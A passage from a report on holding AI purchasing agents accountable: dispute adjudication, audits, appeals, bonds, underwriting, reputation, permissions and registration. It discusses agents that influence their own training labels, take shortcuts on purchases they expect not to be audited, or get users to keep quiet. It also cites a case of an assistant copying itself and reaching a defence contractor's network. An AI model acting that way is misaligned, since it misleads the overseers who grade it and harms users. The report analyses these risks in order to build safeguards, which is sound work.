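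One safeguard is to replace each side's prose with a list of claims and the record that supports each one. For the $390 flight, the adjudicator would see the signed instruction, the fare terms and the ticket, but not the agent's account of why it chose that fare. The software that makes the list could introduce errors, so both sides would need a chance to correct the list.

### AI as an assistant or mediator

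An AI model can help with a dispute without deciding it. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for insurance and domain-name disputes that separates the facts both sides accept from those they dispute. In one case, an insurer and a vehicle's owner disagreed about whether the vehicle was stolen before or after the insurance began. The system can suggest which side is stronger, but a person makes the ruling. A developer could use the ruling as a label, though the person may just follow the system's suggestion.

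AI mediators help the two sides reach their own agreement. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had people play sellers in a dispute with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an inexperienced human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than the human ones did and suggested more trade-offs.

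A mediator may serve both sides well but produce little information for training. If a seller gives a partial refund and the buyer deletes a bad review, nobody has decided whether the listing was misleading. A developer should therefore record a mediated case as settled, not as a win for either side.

### Della Penna's result on paid advice

Better adjudicators would reduce the agent's influence on its own label, but some influence would probably remain. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, works out how much influence a payment system can allow before honest reporting stops being the best strategy. The paper considers an adviser who writes a report, such as a recommendation about which supplier to hire. The client uses it to make a decision and later pays the adviser according to a label, such as a judgment of how good the advice was.

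The report should influence the decision, since that is the purpose of advice. It should not influence the label used to pay the adviser, because the adviser could then earn more by impressing the evaluator than by being right. If it has some influence anyway, honesty is still the adviser's best choice when:

γ > D + 2Lε

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| γ | The smallest amount by which an honest report out-earns a dishonest one, on average, when an independent label sets the payment | Must exceed 0.3 |
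| D | The most the adviser could gain outside the payment by steering the decision, for instance through a supplier's commission | 0.1 |
| L | The most that a change in the label can change the payment | 1 |
| ε | Leakage: the largest difference in the probability of any result between the label in use and the independent label | 0.1 |

An independent label is one produced without using the adviser's own report, apart from its effect on the client's decision. With the example values, the right-hand side is:

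0.1 + 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.3

If payments range from $0 to $100, the theorem guarantees honesty only if an honest report earns the adviser over $30 more, on average, than any dishonest one. If the difference is smaller, the adviser might still be honest.

Leakage counts twice because it can reduce the payment for an honest report and increase the payment for a dishonest one. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be yes or no, but a biased evaluator says yes 60% of the time. An adviser who earns $100 for matching the evaluator gets an average of $60 for saying yes and $40 for saying no. With an independent label, either answer would earn an average of $50. A leakage of 0.1 therefore makes saying yes worth $20 more than saying no, even if the adviser cannot influence the evaluator. Della Penna's ε covers this fixed bias as well as the adviser's own influence.

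Larger payments solve only part of the problem. Doubling every payment doubles γ and L but leaves D unchanged if the adviser's outside interest stays the same. If γ is 0.25 in the example, the condition fails at the original payments but holds once they more than double. If γ is 0.15, the condition fails at any payment level because leakage alone costs 0.2 for every 0.15 that honesty gains, so the operator has to reduce the leakage.

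#### What carries over to disputes

For disputes, the theorem suggests using different evidence for the refund and for training. The agent's explanation could help decide who gets the $390, while the training label came from the signed instruction and the airline's fare terms. Not all of the theorem's assumptions fit disputes equally well:

| Assumption | How well it fits a dispute |
|---|---|
| The payment has a maximum and a minimum | Well, if the developer limits the reward |
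| An independent label exists and rewards honesty | Only where someone can check the facts without relying on the agent |
| The other advisers are honest | Poorly, because the user or merchant may lie |
| The adviser chooses whatever pays best | Roughly, because training pushes a model towards higher rewards but may not find the best strategy |
| Advisers do not collude or use several identities | Poorly, if one operator controls several agents |

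The theorem also concerns only honest reporting, which is narrower than good conduct. If an agent books the wrong flight and admits the mistake, it has reported honestly, but the user still has the wrong ticket, so the developer needs a separate reward for the booking itself. The theorem assumes that every report receives a label, so it does not address disputes that users never file.

Developers can test for leakage by giving the adjudicator the same case with the agent's own defence and with a different or blank one. Suppose the adjudicator rules for the user in 60% of trials with the agent's defence and 70% with a blank one. If nothing else changed, the agent's defence lowered the user's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. This test can reveal leakage but cannot rule it out, because a different defence might have a larger effect.

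### Random audits

An auditor can provide independent labels by checking a random sample of purchases, whether or not anyone complained. After each purchase is complete, the operator or a regulator selects it for audit with a known probability. The auditor compares the user's instruction with the receipt and the merchant's terms, and may ask the user whether the goods arrived.

Auditors have to select purchases unpredictably. If the agent knew that they checked only purchases above $100, it could learn in training to take shortcuts on cheaper ones. The audited party also should not supply the only copy of the evidence. Chargebacks911, for example, allegedly sent banks screenshots of pages that many buyers had never seen.

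#### What a 1% audit finds

Suppose an auditor checks 1% of the million purchases, and 0.5% of all purchases are harmful:

10,000 audits × 0.005 = 50 harmful purchases

Each audited purchase represents 100, so the 50 harms found give an estimated total of 5,000. With sampling variation, the number found would usually fall between 36 and 64, which gives an estimate between 3,600 and 6,400. On average, users would have disputed only 15 of the 50 and won 12 of those disputes, so rulings would miss the other 38.

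Audits can also distinguish harm rates of 0.5% and 2%, which could produce identical dispute records in the earlier example. An audit would find about 50 harmful purchases at the lower rate and 200 at the higher rate.

If each audit costs $5, the total is $50,000. That is $1,000 for each harmful purchase found, or 5 cents for every purchase the agents made. For an agent that earns 10 cents per purchase, audits would cost half of those earnings.

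Auditors can find more harm for the same money by checking suspicious purchases more often. Suppose monitoring software flags 4,000 purchases, of which 3,000 are harmful, as in the earlier example. Auditors could check 2,000 flagged purchases and 8,000 of the other 996,000. They would find about 1,500 harmful purchases in the first group and 16 in the second. Flagged purchases had a 1 in 2 chance of selection and the others had a 1 in 124.5 chance, so the estimate is:

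1,500 × 2 + 16 × 124.5 = about 5,000

The margin of error falls from about 1,400 to about 1,000, and the developer gets 30 times as many confirmed examples. Without the weights, anyone looking at the audit results would think that 15% of purchases were harmful.

Auditors need to be very accurate when harm is rare. If they wrongly classed 1% of harmless purchases as harmful, they would add about 100 false cases to the 50 real ones and triple the estimated harm rate. Having a second auditor check those 150 cases would cost only $750 and remove most of the false ones, unless the two auditors tended to make the same mistakes.

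#### Using audits in training

Fifty examples are too few to train most agents, but they can show whether a reward model's scores are reliable. Audits also make it possible to penalize an agent without relying on complaints. If a shortcut earns the agent $10 and auditors check 1% of purchases, a $1,000 penalty would cancel the gain on average, even if the agent persuaded every user to stay silent. But rare, large penalties make training noisy, so a higher audit rate with a smaller penalty may work better.

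In Della Penna's model, auditing a random share p of cases reduces leakage from ε to (1 − p)ε. With γ at 0.25 and the other example values unchanged, the client would have to audit more than a quarter of reports to guarantee honesty. Auditing 1% may be enough to measure harm but would do little to reduce leakage.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated random audits on public fraud data. The system could make decisions automatically only where past audits showed that the risk was low enough, and people reviewed everything else. On one set of online card payments, with a three-day wait for results, human workload changed as follows:

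| Share of payments audited | Payments that people had to review in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

The system needed evidence from audits to automate many decisions, but conducting many audits took up the time that automation had saved.

Deng also proved that old audits cannot guarantee the current level of risk without an assumed limit on how fast it could have changed. In the same data, with 10% of payments audited, the system automated 84% of decisions when Deng assumed no change, but only 5% when Deng allowed the risk to grow each day by 2.5% of the maximum permitted risk. This would seriously constrain an agent whose developer releases new versions every few hours. An audit of last month's version could still reveal a common mistake, but it would be weak evidence that today's version is safe.

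### Appeals

Appeals are most useful when the second adjudicator can check something the first one did not. Du and colleagues found that reviewers often overturned decisions because they made extra checks, such as confirming that an invoice was authentic. In their data, overturned cases had more than twice as many checks as upheld ones. An appeal over the flight might succeed if the user produces the original conversation, showing that the agent left out the word "refundable".

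A second AI opinion on the same file may add little. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares two kinds of AI judge and finds that they make mistakes in the same places. Having the language models reason longer changed their overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

The second adjudicator should also decide before seeing the first ruling. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two AI judges that checked whether an agent had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false expert opinion that the job had failed, and it accepted that opinion despite its own check.

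It matters who can appeal. Suppose appeals correct 75% of wrong rulings and wrongly reverse 10% of correct ones. In the example of a million purchases, the results would be:

| Who appeals every loss | Upheld disputes over harmful purchases | Upheld disputes over harmless purchases | Share of upheld disputes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,200 | 796 | 60% |
| Operators only | 1,080 | 199 | 84% |
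| Operators and users | 1,305 | 318 | 80% |

If only operators appealed, the upheld disputes would be the most accurate, but they would include 120 fewer harmful purchases than with no appeals. Operators might be the only ones to appeal even if users had the right to, because an operator cares about its whole record while a user may have only $80 at stake. Free appeals would help users. A developer could also send a random sample of all rulings, including those nobody appealed, to a second adjudicator to measure errors against either side.

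Some appeals will concern the adjudicator's use of AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI. Such reliance can be hard to detect if the ruling contains no obvious mistakes, so adjudicators should disclose what the software did. Developers should also keep a ruling out of training until the time for appeals has passed.

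### Choosing the adjudicator

An operator that can choose its adjudicator can improve its record without improving its agent. In the example, adjudicators uphold 80% of disputes over harmful purchases and 40% of disputes over harmless ones. If the operator switched to an adjudicator that upheld 60% and 20% respectively, upheld disputes would fall by 35%, from 1,996 to 1,298.

Some AI judges score more leniently than others. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) compares four models that scored the same responses to customer complaints. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B tended to give higher scores than GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the judges ranked the customer-service agents in a similar order, with an agreement score of 0.77, where 1 means identical rankings. Comparisons between agents can therefore be fairly reliable if the same judge scores every agent, but are misleading if each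 operator picks its own judge.

Shopping platforms also have different standards of proof. A merchant in the Chinese study said one platform asked buyers for photographs or the outer box, while another only required them to say that an item was broken. A merchant's record would then depend partly on which platform its customers used.

Della Penna's rules for independent labels cover more than the choice of judge. The adviser also should not write the summary that the evaluator reads or supply the evaluation criteria. Without these rules, an operator in a dispute could accept a strict adjudicator but describe the complaint as being about whether the airline delivered a ticket, omitting that the user had asked for a refundable one.

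Assigning cases to adjudicators at random would prevent operators from choosing lenient ones. It would also make leniency measurable, because each adjudicator would receive a similar mix of cases. Operators could pay into a common fund so that no adjudicator depended on one operator for work. The system should exclude adjudicators built on the same family of models as the agent. It should also limit how often an operator can test draft defences on an adjudicator, because an operator with unlimited tests could try hundreds of versions and submit the one most likely to succeed.

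## Escrow, bonds, reputation and permissions: accountability without retraining

A ruling can affect an agent without being used to train it. It can move money, change the agent's public record, restrict what the agent may do without asking, or remove it from a marketplace. This requires someone to hold money before anything goes wrong and someone to be able to cut off the agent's access.

### Bonds and challenges

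Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose a system of this kind for work that people or AI agents delegate to others. It is meant especially for tasks whose quality is a matter of judgment:

1. Before starting, the agent's side puts a bond into escrow, an account that neither side can empty alone. The client's payment waits there too.
2. The agent delivers the work, and the system presumes that it succeeded.
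3. The client can challenge the work within a fixed period by posting a bond of the same size.
4. If software cannot settle the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents makes a ruling.
5. The ruling determines who gets the money and goes on the agent's record.

A smart contract, a program that releases money when preset conditions are met, would make the payments. If the client finds a mistake after the challenge period, the agent's side keeps its money, but the agent's reputation still suffers.

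The main difference from a chargeback is that both sides have something to lose. A cardholder who disputes a payment stakes nothing, and the bank has to recover the money from a merchant that may already have spent it.

### When a challenge is worth making

Suppose an agent's operator posts a $390 bond before booking a flight, and the user then finds the ticket is non-refundable. To challenge the booking, the user must also post $390 and spend $30 worth of time gathering evidence. If the user wins, the operator's bond pays for the ticket. If the user loses, the operator keeps the user's bond. These sums and the rule for the loser's bond are invented.

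Let W be what the user gains by winning, B the user's bond, c the cost of the evidence and p the chance of winning. A challenge pays on average if:

pW − (1 − p)B − c > 0

which means:

p > (B + c) ÷ (W + B)

With a matching bond, the user needs a better than 54% chance of winning. In the earlier example of a million purchases, adjudicators upheld 80% of disputes over harmful purchases and 40% of disputes over harmless ones. At those rates, the size of the user's bond has these effects:

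| User's bond | Chance of winning needed | Average result of a justified challenge | Average result of a false challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | +$282 | +$126 |
| $210 | 40% | +$240 | $0 |
| $390 | 54% | +$204 | −$108 |

A matching bond makes false challenges unprofitable and keeps justified ones worthwhile, but it is larger than necessary, since any bond above $210 would deter the false challenge. With a matching bond, an honest user has a one in five chance of losing $420, and a user without a spare $390 cannot challenge at all.

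Bonds also depend heavily on the adjudicator. If the panel upheld only half of justified challenges, an honest user would lose $30 on average and would do better not to challenge, however bad the agent was. Bonds also work less well for small purchases. For an $80 lamp with a matching bond and the same $30 of effort, the user would need a 69% chance of winning to break even.

### The price of presuming success

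The system counts a transaction as a success if nobody complains, although most harmed users never do. In the example of a million purchases, the agents' records would show a failure rate of 0.2% instead of the true 0.5%.

The bond is also a weaker deterrent when users don't challenge harmful purchases. The operator loses its bond after only 24% of them, so a $390 mistake costs it about $94 on average. An operator that cared only about money would not spend $100 to prevent that mistake. Requiring users to post bonds too could further reduce the number of challenges and the operator's expected loss.

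A longer challenge period would give users more time to notice mistakes but tie up the operator's money for longer. For an operator that makes 1,000 bookings a month and posts $390 for each, a 30-day period ties up $390,000 and a 120-day period ties up $1.56 million. If that money costs 10% a year, the cost per booking rises from about $3 to $13.

A shared reserve would be much cheaper. At the example's rates, the operator could expect about eight upheld disputes over 4,000 bookings. A reserve of $7,800 would cover 20 of them and cost less than 10 cents per booking, provided mistakes happen independently.

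Where possible, a check before payment is better than either arrangement. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a task until someone can verify each part. For example, software could confirm that a ticket is refundable before releasing the money, so nobody would need to complain, though it could not confirm that a hotel is pleasant.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for handling money when people hire AI agents. The standard separates the agent's fee from any money the agent handles for the user. An escrow account can hold the fee until someone checks the work, but it cannot protect the $390 for the flight in the same way, because the agent must spend that money before there is a ticket to check.

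An underwriter can protect the user's money instead. It charges the user a premium, promises to cover specified losses up to a limit, and may require the operator to post collateral. Each job passes through five stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Request | The user, or an assistant agent acting for the user, describes the task |
| Negotiation | Both sides sign terms that define success and set deadlines |
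| Transaction | The user puts the fee in escrow, the underwriter sets its terms, and the agent receives the user's money and does the work |
| Evaluation | An evaluator compares the evidence with the signed terms, and the user can file a claim |
| Closed | The remaining payments are complete |

In Hua and colleagues' example, an agent exchanges $10 for Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium is 20 cents and the operator posts $1 as collateral. The user's assistant can release the $10 only if the user or the underwriter also approves. If the operator refuses to post collateral, the job is cancelled unless the user agrees to bear the whole risk.

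Unlike the bonded challenge system, the standard releases the fee only after an evaluation, so it doesn't assume that work succeeded because nobody challenged it. But someone has to pay for the evaluation, and the evaluator could still make mistakes.

#### Pricing the risk

The underwriter in the study sets its premium with this formula:

premium = p × (1 − k) × M × (1 + λ)

Here p is the estimated chance of failure, M is the user's money, k is the share of M covered by collateral, and λ is a markup for costs and profit. If the $390 flight booking has a 2% chance of failing and collateral covers a quarter of the price, the premium before markup is 0.02 × 0.75 × $390 = $5.85. A 50% markup raises it to $8.78.

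Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which the average chance of failure was 15%. With no markup, users bought cover for 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost $1,412. With a 10% markup, the underwriter made $3,419. At a 100% markup, users bought cover for only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

These figures somewhat overstate the system's benefit, because the users' losses exclude the premiums they paid. The simulation also gave each job a fixed chance of failure, so it could not show whether financial pressure makes operators more careful. Failures fell by 12% to 23%, depending on the markup, because collateral requirements stopped some jobs from going ahead. Some of those jobs would have succeeded. False declines, in which legitimate card payments are refused, make card fraud rates look better in the same way.

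The underwriter's knowledge of the risks mattered more than its markup. When it missed every real risk, it charged nothing, covered 82% of jobs, and lost $67,483. An underwriter for AI agents could easily make a milder version of this mistake, because claims on one version of a model may still be arriving after the developer has released the next.

### Payment, reputation, permissions and removal

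A developer can fix a fault for every user of its model, but most consequences of a ruling fall on the operator first:

| Consequence | Who feels it first | How it could reach the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The operator or its underwriter | The operator recovers the money under its contract, or underwriters charge more to cover agents that use the model |
| Lower reputation | The operator, through lost business | Public records name the model and its version |
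| Narrower permissions | The operator, and users who have to approve more actions | Usage falls, and the platform reports which action led to the limit |
| Removal | The operator, and users who relied on the agent | The developer loses a customer, or platforms block the faulty version everywhere |

With products like Muse and Dots, one company is both developer and operator, so all four affect it directly. When the developer and operator are different companies, a fine of a few hundred dollars may never reach anyone who can change the model. Restricting the agent's permissions or removing it prevents it from repeating the action even if nobody responds to the incentive.

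#### Reputation

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests building reputation from digitally signed credentials. For example, a marketplace could certify that an agent had completed 500 bookings, and the agent could show that credential to its next client. Regulators could have credentials revoked if the agent broke the rules. But an agent that keeps its own credentials could hide the unflattering ones, so clients would also need a complete record of rulings that the operator could not edit.

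Even a complete record can be misleading, because an agent can choose which tasks it accepts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An agent that succeeds on 99.9% of grocery orders may be a worse choice for booking a complicated trip than one that succeeds on 97% of flight bookings. Keeping a separate record for each type of task would reduce this problem.

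It is also unclear how long a bad ruling should count against an agent. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask whether one accidental breach of contract should permanently blacklist an agent. They cite theoretical work in which long records help people cooperate, and other work in which erasing records stops clients from concentrating on a few agents with long, favourable histories. They also raise the possibility that agents could trade their records in a market. A careless operator could then buy a good reputation.

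#### Permissions

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes spending caps and compulsory human oversight for low-trust agents, and more freedom for agents with good records. After the ruling on the flight, a platform could keep the agent's $400 limit but require the user's approval for any non-refundable fare. Cutting the limit to $100 would also prevent the mistake, but it would stop the agent from booking most flights.

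The best restriction is often narrow, and a narrow restriction requires a ruling that names the faulty action. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests start to approve them without looking closely.

When an agent hires another agent, it should pass on only the permissions that the smaller task needs. For example, an agent that searches for fares doesn't need the user's payment card. This limits the damage from a mistake even before anyone rules on a dispute.

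#### Removal

*Intelligent AI Delegation* also proposes automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel an agent's access if its reputation suddenly falls. Cutting off access quickly is useful when an agent can make hundreds of purchases in an hour. But the paper also lists false reports by competitors as a threat, and these reports could trip the breaker.

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes three levels of oversight. AI monitors would flag suspicious activity, automated adjudicators could freeze accounts or transactions while they gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. A platform could suspend an agent briefly and wait for a ruling before making the suspension permanent, which would do less damage than removing the agent immediately.

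### An agent that returns under a new identity

Removing an operator from a marketplace does little if it can return the next day under a new account. If an operator earns $5,000 from misleading bookings before being removed, and a new account costs $10, it has a strong incentive to return. The marketplace could require a $5,000 deposit from new operators, but that would exclude many honest ones. It could also limit new agents to small purchases until they had built up a record, which would make each new identity less valuable but would also restrict honest newcomers.

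Registration is meant to solve the problem by tying each agent to someone who cannot be replaced so easily. Hadfield and Koh compare it to the way companies have to register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts. One option they discuss is to require every agent that makes contracts to have an identified person or company legally accountable for everything it does. *Virtual Agent Economies* raises the possibility of making it illegal to deal with unregistered agents.

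The register would have to identify the people behind each company, because an operator could register its agents through many companies, as AH Media allegedly did with its merchant accounts. For some purposes, *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests "proof of personhood", which shows that a unique human controls an account. One method scans the person's iris, which is an intrusive requirement for routine tasks such as having an agent buy groceries.

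Copies of an agent also need entries. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose recording each copy under the original's entry, so that cancelling the original's authority also cancels every copy's. They argue that economies with autonomous machines cannot keep working without infrastructure like the system they designed, but linked entries would be useful even if that much stronger claim were false.

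Hadfield and Koh identify a legal objection to holding the registered person responsible for everything an AI agent does. The law seldom makes people pay for harm they could not foresee or prevent, and someone who appoints a human agent is normally liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. An instruction such as "go make $1 million" makes both limits hard to apply. Legislators could impose liability anyway and let operators insure against it, but cautious people might then stop using AI agents for useful work.

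Registration can also be hard to enforce. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. Registration is easy to enforce in the first two settings. On the open internet, it works only if banks, merchants and websites turn unregistered agents away. Large US banks already refuse some agents, but an agent paying in cryptocurrency might not need a bank.

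### An operator that cannot pay

A bond solves this problem up to its value, because the money is already in escrow when the dispute begins. But requiring bonds favours large operators, which can borrow more cheaply. A small company with a better agent might lose business because it could not afford the bond.

The Agentic Risk Standard allows an operator that can't or won't post collateral to work for users who waive their protection, and the simulated users waived it half the time. In practice, the weakest operators might attract the users who most need a low price. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury good, and propose a minimum standard of reliability for everyone. For purchases, a platform could fund basic cover from a small charge on every transaction and let users waive only the cover above that minimum.

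Some legal scholars want the agent itself to be able to pay. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that the person behind an agent may be bankrupt, dead, abroad or impossible to find. It proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI models would run. The A-corp would hold money, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Each of its legally valid actions would carry a digital certificate, so a court could trace the action to the corporation and its owners.

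Arbel and colleagues also argue that holding people liable is not enough. If a shop employee attacks a customer, the law can punish the employee as well as the shop, because the shop often could not have known what the employee planned. They expect an AI model that manages a corporation to respond to penalties too, because it needs money and computing power to pursue its goals. The threat of losing them should make it more careful, even if nobody retrains it.

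That argument depends on the model having reasonably stable goals and taking the penalty into account. Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models chose consistently, as if they had preferences. They also cite researchers who dispute whether those preferences are stable, and they consider the evidence insufficient to treat AI agents like the rational agents of economics textbooks.

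An A-corp does not guarantee payment either. One with $100 in its account cannot refund a $390 ticket, and an owner could set up many underfunded corporations to protect their wealth. Arbel and colleagues would let courts pursue owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm, but this brings back the question of what an owner could have foreseen. Requiring each corporation to hold a minimum balance would be simpler and would work much like a bond.

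### Many copies that fail together

The $7,800 reserve in the flight example was safe only because mistakes occurred independently. Suppose 100 operators use the same model and each keeps a reserve of that size. A faulty update makes the model misread refund terms, and each operator books 100 wrong tickets before anyone notices.

Cost to each operator: 100 × $390 = $39,000

Cost to all operators: 100 × $39,000 = $3.9 million

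The operators' reserves total $780,000, a fifth of what they owe. Sharing one large fund would not help, because all the operators need the money at the same time. An underwriter that covered them all would have the same problem.

Hadfield and Koh warn that copied agents could make correlated mistakes across many firms. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", when the stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse.

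Penalizing operators one at a time is a slow way to deal with a fault in a model they share. If 100 operators use a model that makes the same mistake when booking flights, and a marketplace removes one of them, the other 99 continue to make it. Every ruling should therefore record the model and version, so that a marketplace can spot the pattern and suspend flight bookings by that version for all operators. The suspension would also affect users whose agents had done nothing wrong, which is a reason to limit it to the faulty task.

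Correlated mistakes are another reason to make the developer share the losses, because the developer can reduce the risk by releasing each update to a few operators first.

### A chain of agents with divided fault

Suppose the user's assistant hires a travel agent, which hires a third agent to search for fares. The search agent wrongly labels a $390 ticket refundable, the travel agent books it without checking, and the assistant accepts the booking.

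*Intelligent AI Delegation* makes liability follow the contracts. The user claims against the assistant's operator, which claims against the travel agent's operator, which claims against the search agent's operator, so nobody can avoid responsibility by blaming a subcontractor. Each agent also passes up a signed record of the work it checked, so an adjudicator can see where the error entered.

The user benefits from having only one opponent. If the search agent's operator has disappeared, the travel agent's operator bears the loss, which gives it a reason to choose its suppliers carefully. But each agent needs more time to challenge its supplier than its client has to challenge it. If the user has 30 days to challenge the assistant and the travel agent has only 10 days to challenge the search agent, a complaint on day 20 leaves the travel agent's operator with no claim on the search agent's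 bond.

Passing a small loss along the chain can also cost more than it is worth. If each of three disputes costs each side $30 of effort, the total is $180 for a $390 ticket. In a long chain, the first operator may also know nothing about the agent that made the mistake. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent's side must either accept responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority.

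*Virtual Agent Economies* instead proposes treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable body, like a company. The user could then get a refund without waiting for an adjudicator to divide the fault among the agents. This suits a stable group with shared funds better than agents that join for one task and then vanish. In an invented case in *How to Count AIs*, a home assistant tries to improve a slow internet connection by creating 17 copies of itself and consulting several other models. The network ends up using a defence contractor's connection, and some of the agents no longer exist by the time investigators arrive. Someone would have to accept responsibility for such a group before it started work.

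### A harm larger than any bond

The agent that books a $390 flight may also hold the user's passport details, email password and card number, and a leak of these could cost far more than the ticket. Hua and colleagues note that users often have to give an agent access to money, code or credentials before they can check its work, which can make the possible loss hard to limit in advance. The underwriter they describe pays the user's loss only up to the policy's limit.

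Some harms have no agreed price. Hua and colleagues include defamation, loss of privacy and psychological harm among these. The harm from the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police is another example.

Raising the bond does not solve this. If a leak could cause $1 million of harm, a $1 million bond would exclude almost every operator, while a $390 bond would hardly affect how carefully operators guard the data.

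Permissions are more useful because they can prevent harm. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends treating reversible and irreversible actions differently. An agent could draft an email freely but need approval to send it. It would get access to sensitive systems only for the task at hand, and might also need a person's approval. An agent booking travel, for example, could have access to a passport number for one hour to make one booking.

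For the most dangerous uses, a ruling would come too late. Hadfield and Koh suggest licensing agents before they work in areas such as law, finance or critical infrastructure, as governments already do for some human occupations. They also ask whether some agents are too dangerous to allow into markets at all. Past rulings could help a regulator decide what to test before granting a licence, but a clean record of booking flights would be very weak evidence that an agent could safely run a power grid.
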